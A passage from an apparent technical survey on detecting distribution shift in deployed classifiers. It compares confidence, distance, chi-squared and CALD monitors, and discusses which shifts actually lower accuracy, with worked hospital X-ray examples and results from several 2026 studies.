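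Saeed and colleagues applied CUSUM to the maximum probability, the nearest-neighbour distance and a risk score that predicts errors mainly from the output probabilities. They also ran a chi-squared test on the predicted labels in a moving window of 50 inputs. The table gives detection rates when every later input came from the shifted source, with Qwen3-0.6B first and Qwen3-4B second.

| Detector | New domain | New classes | Class-prior shift | False alarms |
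|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Risk score | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 3% |
| Predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 6%, 10% |

The distance and risk scores detected 97% to 100% of new domains and new classes, after an average of 2 to 13 inputs. But no confidence or distance score detected class-prior shift in more than 1% of streams, including mixtures in which half of the later inputs had shifted. Under class-prior shift, the inputs were still ordinary news articles, and the models remained as confident as before.

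The predicted-label test compares the observed count O_k for each option with the expected count E_k:

X² = Σ_k (O_k − E_k)²/E_k

At the hospital's usual rate, 25 of 50 X-rays would be expected in each class. A split of 40 and 10 gives X² = 18, well above 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for two classes. The alarm takes time because the window still contains older images after the shift begins. When 20 of the 50 images come from the new population, the expected split is 31 to 19 and X² is about 2.9, below the threshold. In the study by Saeed and colleagues, the average delay was about 36 inputs.

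Representations can still contain information about class proportions, despite the 0% result. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how typical each input is, whereas MMD compares the whole distribution and can detect that one cluster has grown. Roschewitz and colleagues detected some prevalence shifts with MMD on representations, though fewer than with outputs. The chi-squared test also had an easier task than in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, because the most common class was 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

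Predicted proportions show that something has changed but not why. If the model's pneumonia predictions rise to 80%, the hospital can check the true diagnoses of a random sample of 50 patients. About 44 cases of pneumonia would match the 87.5% expected from an outbreak, while about 25 would suggest that the model has started misclassifying normal images. True labels are also needed when the model cannot distinguish the classes whose proportions have changed.

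### Changes over time in time-series models

Hospitals also monitor continuous measurements, such as heart rate. A time-series foundation model converts a window of readings into a representation, and the change may lie in the order of the readings as well as in their values. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, tested which changes three models register. They generated artificial readings from

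x_t = μ + φ(x_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t

where μ is the average level, ε_t is random noise and φ controls how long a deviation persists. In some windows of 128 readings, they changed the level or the amount of noise halfway through. In others they added a steady trend, and the rest they left alone. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of the four kinds each window was.

The table gives macro-F1, an average score over the four kinds that both missed cases and false identifications lower. Guessing would score about 0.25. One comparison classifier used simple statistics, such as the mean, spread, slope and correlation between successive readings.

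| Input to the classifier | Full-strength change | 25% strength | 12% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos2 | 0.924 | 0.680 | 0.396 |
| MOMENT | 0.891 | 0.620 | 0.373 |
| TOTEM | 0.741 | 0.436 | 0.268 |
| Simple statistics | 0.975 | 0.617 | 0.384 |

Simple statistics detected large changes best, so a hospital would not need a foundation model to detect them. Chronos2 was slightly better at detecting weak changes, and its advantage grew with longer windows. With 512 readings and a change at 12% strength, Chronos2 scored 0.643 and the simple statistics scored 0.503.

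The models also lost different information. TOTEM's representations of windows with a weak change in level often looked like those of windows with no change, while Chronos2's and MOMENT's representations still reflected changes in the amount of noise. All three models' representations changed gradually as φ increased. They did not jump at φ = 1, where the readings stop returning to their average level, a change statisticians treat as a sharp boundary.

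These results probably overstate how well monitoring would work, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of each change and the data were synthetic. MMD or a distance score would have to find the same changes without labelled examples. The changes in level also occurred within a window. If a model subtracts each window's average before computing the representation, a patient whose heart rate is 20 beats per minute higher throughout the window can produce the same representation as before, so the hospital should monitor the average separately.

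Persistence also affects the tests themselves. With φ = 0.6, the value used in the main experiment, 128 successive readings contain about as much information about the average as 32 independent ones, so a KS or permutation test that treats all 128 as independent will raise too many false alarms. Shuffling long blocks of readings instead of single ones preserves most of the dependence and reduces the number of false alarms.

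## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A batch test can detect that a hospital's images have changed, but some changes, like those in MNIST's sixes and the census data, do not lower the model's accuracy. A shift is harmful only if it lowers accuracy by more than a stated margin. Distance from the reference data is an unreliable guide to harm because it does not depend on where the model makes its mistakes.

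### Moving along the boundary or across it

Nguyen and colleagues test two shifts that move two-dimensional Gaussian data by similar amounts. One slides the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which is harmless, and the other rotates the boundary, which is harmful.

An example with invented numbers shows how the scores respond. Normal images cluster around (−1.5, 0) and pneumonia images around (1.5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The two classes are equally common. The model's boundary is the vertical axis, and its probabilities are correct for the reference data. In one new batch, both clusters move up by 1.5. In another, the cluster centres rotate by 60 degrees around the origin, which also moves each centre by 1.5. The model's boundary stays in place in both batches.

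| Batch | Accuracy | Average MSP | Average squared distance from nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 93% | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Moved along the boundary | 93% | 0.93 | 4.1 |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 77% | 0.87 | 3.5 |

The upward shift leaves every image as far from the model's boundary as before, so neither accuracy nor maximum softmax probability (MSP) changes. The rotation brings both clusters closer to the boundary, and accuracy falls by 16 points. But the distance score rises more for the harmless upward shift, because some of the rotated images land near the other class's centre. MSP ranks the two shifts correctly, but it falls by only 6 points under the rotation, which understates the harm.

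Maximum softmax probability (MSP) can also fail completely. If the class centres rotate by 180 degrees, the two classes swap places. The overall distribution of images is unchanged and average MSP is still 0.93, but accuracy is only 7%. This is concept shift, which no test on unlabelled images can detect.

### The region where the model errs

Lemma A.12 in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues gives the exact link between a shift and its harm. The change in accuracy depends only on how much data moves into or out of the region where the model errs. Let r be the frequency of a given image and label in the new data divided by their frequency in the reference data. Then

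accuracy before − accuracy after = average of (r − 1) × error

where the average is over the reference data and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose faint early pneumonia makes up 10% of the reference images, and the model misses every such case but classifies every other image correctly. If faint cases become twice as common, r is 2 for them and accuracy falls by (2 − 1) × 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If they become half as common, accuracy rises by 5 points. If the share of women falls from 44% to 25% while faint cases stay at 10%, accuracy stays at 90%, even if a test easily detects the new sex ratio.

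The lemma assumes that every kind of case in the new data had some chance of appearing in the reference data, so it does not cover a disease that was absent from the reference data.

The size of a shift limits how much harm it can do. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same region. This includes the region where the model errs, so accuracy cannot change by more than this distance. Nguyen and colleagues state a looser limit of twice the distance. A large loss of accuracy therefore requires a large shift in the joint distribution of images and labels, though a large shift may cause no loss.

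Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based on features alone can flag all harmful shifts and only those. The lemma does not prove this by itself, because a monitor could succeed if it had information about where the model errs. But unlabelled images do not provide that information, as the example of the swapped classes shows.

Labels show whether a shift is harmful. If a model's usual accuracy is 90%, a random sample of 200 newly diagnosed cases would almost always reveal a drop to 80%, and would reveal a drop to 85% about 70% of the time. In practice, a hospital would use an unlabelled monitor to decide when those 200 diagnoses are worth collecting, and a monitor that raises an alarm at every change doesn't help with that decision.

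### Fourteen shifts, half of them harmless

To compare monitors on this basis, Nguyen and colleagues tested TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets. Seven are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain images or text. Pretrained models such as DINOv2 convert the images and text into representations, and the tabular model treats each entry of a representation as a column. The table shows TabPFN's accuracy on some of the shifts.

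| Reference data and new data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, then planned hospital admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| A bank's sales calls before and after the 2008 crash | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| Tissue slides from some hospitals, then another | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Heart patients in Cleveland, then in Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| Photographs, then paintings, cartoons and sketches | 99.8% | 72.0% |
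| Forest at 2,000–2,500 metres, then above 3,000 metres | 90.4% | 6.9% |

The benchmark counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 shifts qualify. This margin is cautious because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data. Accuracy on the bank calls falls by 4.4 points, which is just under the margin but more than three standard errors in a sample of 1,280. The loss is probably real, and a bank might want an alarm for it even though the benchmark counts that alarm as false.

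Each monitor gave one score to each batch of 128 cases, and its threshold was set to raise an alarm on 5% of reference batches. The next table averages the published rates over the seven harmful and the seven harmless shifts. An ideal monitor would score 100% in the first column and about 95% in the second.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
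| Mahalanobis | 64% | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Black-box test on softmax | 88% | 47% |
| Black-box test on embeddings | 90% | 37% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 89% | 9% |

MSP did much better than Mahalanobis distance on four of the harmful shifts. On Waterbirds, where the new photographs show birds against an unusual background, MSP raised an alarm on every batch and Mahalanobis distance on 18% of them. On the tissue slides, MSP raised an alarm on 97% of batches and Mahalanobis distance on 43%. Mahalanobis distance was better only for the heart patients, where it detected the shift in every batch and MSP in 74%.

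Nearest-neighbour distance, MMD and the trained classifier detected most harmful shifts but also raised alarms on most harmless ones. Nearest-neighbour distance raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven harmless datasets. A high detection rate on harmful shifts is therefore not evidence that a monitor can distinguish them from harmless ones.

The black-box test on softmax probabilities flagged fewer harmless batches than the same test on embeddings, as Lemma A.12 would suggest, since softmax discards many changes that do not affect the answer. But the difference was modest, and both tests flagged more than half of the harmless batches.

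Some of MSP's false alarms may be avoidable. When the census data changed from men to women, confidence probably rose along with accuracy, so a monitor that responded only to a fall in average MSP might not have raised an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues choose the direction of each baseline score so that its AUROC is at least 0.5, which suggests that their version of MSP can raise an alarm when confidence rises.

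Training a model to withstand shift did not remove the need for a monitor. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version pretrained on synthetic data that change gradually over time. On the new data in the datasets with harmful shift, it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than ordinary TabPFN.

### Testing how easily the predictions can change

Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement). It measures how easily brief training can change the model's predictions on a new batch without making its answers on familiar cases worse.

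1. The hospital sets aside 128 labelled reference cases, called the anchor set.
2. It runs the model on a new batch of 128 unlabelled cases and records the predicted classes.
3. It trains only the model's head for 50 steps, with the aim of keeping the anchor answers correct while changing the recorded predictions.
4. It records the final loss on the anchor set and restores the original head.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on 50 batches of reference data. The new batch triggers an alarm if its anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the losses from those batches.

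The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the anchor set plus a disagreement loss on the batch. For a case with predicted class m, the disagreement loss is

−(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{k≠m} log p_k

This loss falls as probability moves from the predicted class to the others. The X-ray classifier's probabilities of 0.05, 0.94 and 0.02 give a loss of about 3.6. If training changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the loss drops to 0.9.

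If the new batch resembles the anchor set, any change to the head that alters its predictions on the batch also alters its answers on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in representation space, the head can change its predictions there and still fit the anchor set, so a low anchor loss indicates a shift.

Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the learning rate. One training step changes the anchor loss by approximately

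−η(‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 4 and η is 0.01. The anchor loss falls by 0.04 if the gradients are at right angles, but by 0.01 if their dot product is −3.

For a linear head, Nguyen and colleagues show that this product is an average over all pairs of an anchor case a and a batch case e:

g_a · g_e = average of C_ae × (h_a · h_e)

Here C_ae compares the directions in which the two cases push the class probabilities, and h_a · h_e measures how similar their representations are. CALD therefore uses both softmax outputs and representations.

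If the model labels both an anchor case of pneumonia and a batch case as pneumonia, their representations are similar, but the anchor case pushes the pneumonia score up and the batch case pushes it down, so the product is negative. If the model labels the batch case normal, both cases push the pneumonia score up, but their representations, measured from the overall mean, point in opposite directions, so the product is again negative. The conflict disappears only when the batch's representations are nearly at right angles to those of the anchor set.

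Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the expected anchor loss. They checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and none of the shifts was extreme enough to meet it. They then measured the conflict between the gradients directly and found it weaker for the shifted data on nine of the ten datasets. This supports the explanation but does not prove that the method will work on a new dataset.

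CALD is slower than the other monitors. Checking one batch on an H100 GPU takes 8.4 seconds with TabPFN and 2.8 seconds with TabICL, while the baselines take at most 0.7 seconds. Stopping after ten steps saves four-fifths of that time, but lowers the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.845 for TabPFN and from 0.930 to 0.851 for TabICL.

### How well CALD recognises harm

With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% in the seventh, which covers heart patients. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% of the tissue-slide batches and 46% of the Waterbirds batches. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's smaller head caused the lower detection rates.

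CALD raised alarms for harmless shifts in at least 98% of the bank-call batches and at least 92% of the planned hospital admissions. In the two-dimensional test, it raised no alarm for a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations, but it did for harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. It therefore distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones only when the harmless shift is small.

The size of the signal was also a poor guide to harm. With TabPFN, the planned admissions lowered the average anchor loss by 0.352, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The tissue slides lowered the loss by only 0.069 while accuracy fell by 8.9 points, so a hospital that ranked its alarms by size would investigate the harmless shift first.

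Nguyen and colleagues say CALD balanced detection and silence best among the methods they compared. When its results are averaged in the same way as the other monitors', CALD with TabICL detected 95% of harmful shifts and was silent 57% of the time. With TabPFN, the figures were 77% and 47%. MSP detected as many harmful shifts as the TabICL version but was silent only 45% of the time.

That advantage comes entirely from the census data, where MSP always raised an alarm and CALD never did. On the other six harmless datasets, MSP raised no alarm 52% of the time and CALD with TabICL 50%. In the census data, CALD's anchor losses separated the shifted batches from the reference batches perfectly, but the shifted losses were mostly higher, and CALD raises an alarm only at low values. The theory does not predict whether moderate shifts raise or lower the losses, so users can't rely on higher losses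 to prevent false alarms.

The learning rate is another problem, because Nguyen and colleagues chose it using batches already known to have shifted, which a hospital monitoring for an unknown shift does not have. For each model and dataset, they tried rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and chose the largest that gave a stable difference between these batches and reference batches. They selected the smallest rate in four cases, the same four in which the anchor loss moved in the unexpected direction and CALD correctly raised no alarm.

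A fixed rate of 0.001 avoids the need for shifted data, and it lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005. Individual results changed much more: the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769 for a recollected version of CIFAR-10 with TabICL, and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 for the tissue slides with TabPFN. Detecting any shift raises the AUROC, whether or not the shift is harmful, so these figures do not show whether CALD would still raise no alarm on the census data at the fixed rate.

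The fixed rate limits false alarms when the data has not changed. With 50 calibration batches, the theoretical limit is about 7%, and the measured average was between 6.4% and 6.8% under four sets of conditions. The guarantee does not cover harmless shifts, because they are real changes in the data.

### Adding a drop in confidence

Nguyen and colleagues propose a second condition to make CALD more sensitive to harm. The monitor would raise an alarm only if the anchor loss is low and confidence has also dropped. They measure the drop as the average probability of the correct label on the anchor set minus the average MSP on the new batch.

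The extra condition can only remove alarms, so it cannot add false ones. It might have prevented the false alarms for planned admissions, where TabPFN's predictions were slightly more certain than for emergencies (average entropy of 0.297 compared with 0.318).

They also prove that the drop in confidence approximates the drop in accuracy, but only under strong assumptions. The new data must be a mixture of reference data and inputs so unfamiliar that the model gives them all the same prediction. The model's confidence in that prediction must also be about right, which the hospital cannot check without labels.

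The proposed measure can be biased even without a shift. Suppose a two-class model always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Its average probability for the correct label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, while its average MSP is 0.8, so the measured drop is −0.12 instead of zero. Comparing average MSP on the reference data with average MSP on the new batch would avoid this bias, but would still understate the harm when a model stays too confident after a shift, as in the 60-degree rotation example.

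### A distance that includes the labels

Some distances do follow accuracy closely. *TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza et al., 2026) turns a whole labelled dataset into a single vector. It trains TabICL or TabPFN further on synthetic tables. It draws two versions of each table, with different rows and columns, and trains the model to give them similar vectors and to give other tables different ones.

They tested the vectors on nine tasks from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with known shifts. For each task, they measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the reference and shifted test sets. They then ranked the tasks by this distance and compared the result with a ranking by published drop in accuracy, averaged over many kinds of model.

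| Dataset vector | Spearman correlation with the drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabMF, based on TabICL | 0.933 |
| TabMF, based on TabPFN | 0.917 |
| TabICL without further training | 0.850 |
| Hand-designed statistics | 0.733 |
| TabPFN without further training | 0.583 |

Swapping four pairs of neighbouring tasks in a perfect ranking of nine would give the same correlation of 0.933. With so few tasks, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.99. This is good evidence that distance correlates with harm here, but weak evidence that the extra training improved on plain TabICL.

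The result is consistent with Lemma A.12 because TabMF's input includes the correct labels for both the shifted and the reference data. TabMF can therefore respond to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which CALD and MSP cannot detect. But a hospital with those labels could measure its model's accuracy directly, so TabMF is more useful for comparing datasets before anyone has chosen a model. A rank correlation also doesn't provide a threshold above which a distance indicates harm.

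### Old projects, new projects and later code

In software security, distance only partly tracked accuracy. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) studied models that decide whether C or C++ code contains a security flaw. The data contain 8,065 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions often differ by only a few characters, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising a project's coding style.

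One method takes representations from CodeBERT, a language model for code, and rescales them so that every direction has equal variance, much as Mahalanobis distance does. An input's shift score is one minus its average cosine similarity to the k nearest training examples.

A distance score computed from an intermediate layer's representations separated unfamiliar from familiar code with an average AUROC of 0.739. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points under shift, towards the 50% expected from guessing. Distance was therefore informative about accuracy in general.

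Distance was less reliable for comparing different kinds of shift. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested models on code from projects left out of training, such as PostgreSQL, and on flaws disclosed in 2024 in the remaining projects. The 2024 code lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy fell most on the new projects. In terms of Lemma A.12, more of the new projects' code must have shifted into the region where the models err, although it had shifted less overall. A single distance threshold would prioritize the 2024 code over the more harmful shift.

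The comparison rests on only about 148 pairs from new projects and 121 from 2024, so small differences between the groups would be unreliable. The inputs were also easier than in practice, because the researchers cut long functions down to the lines that the repair changed and some surrounding code. This is impossible before anyone has found the flaw.

Many false alarms were repaired functions that closely resembled vulnerable training code. Ievtushenko and colleagues divided the repaired functions into ten groups by how close they were to that code. The classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the functions in the farthest group as vulnerable, compared with 58.8% in the closest group. A monitor that detects only large distances from the training data would tend to miss these errors, because the functions resemble code in that data.
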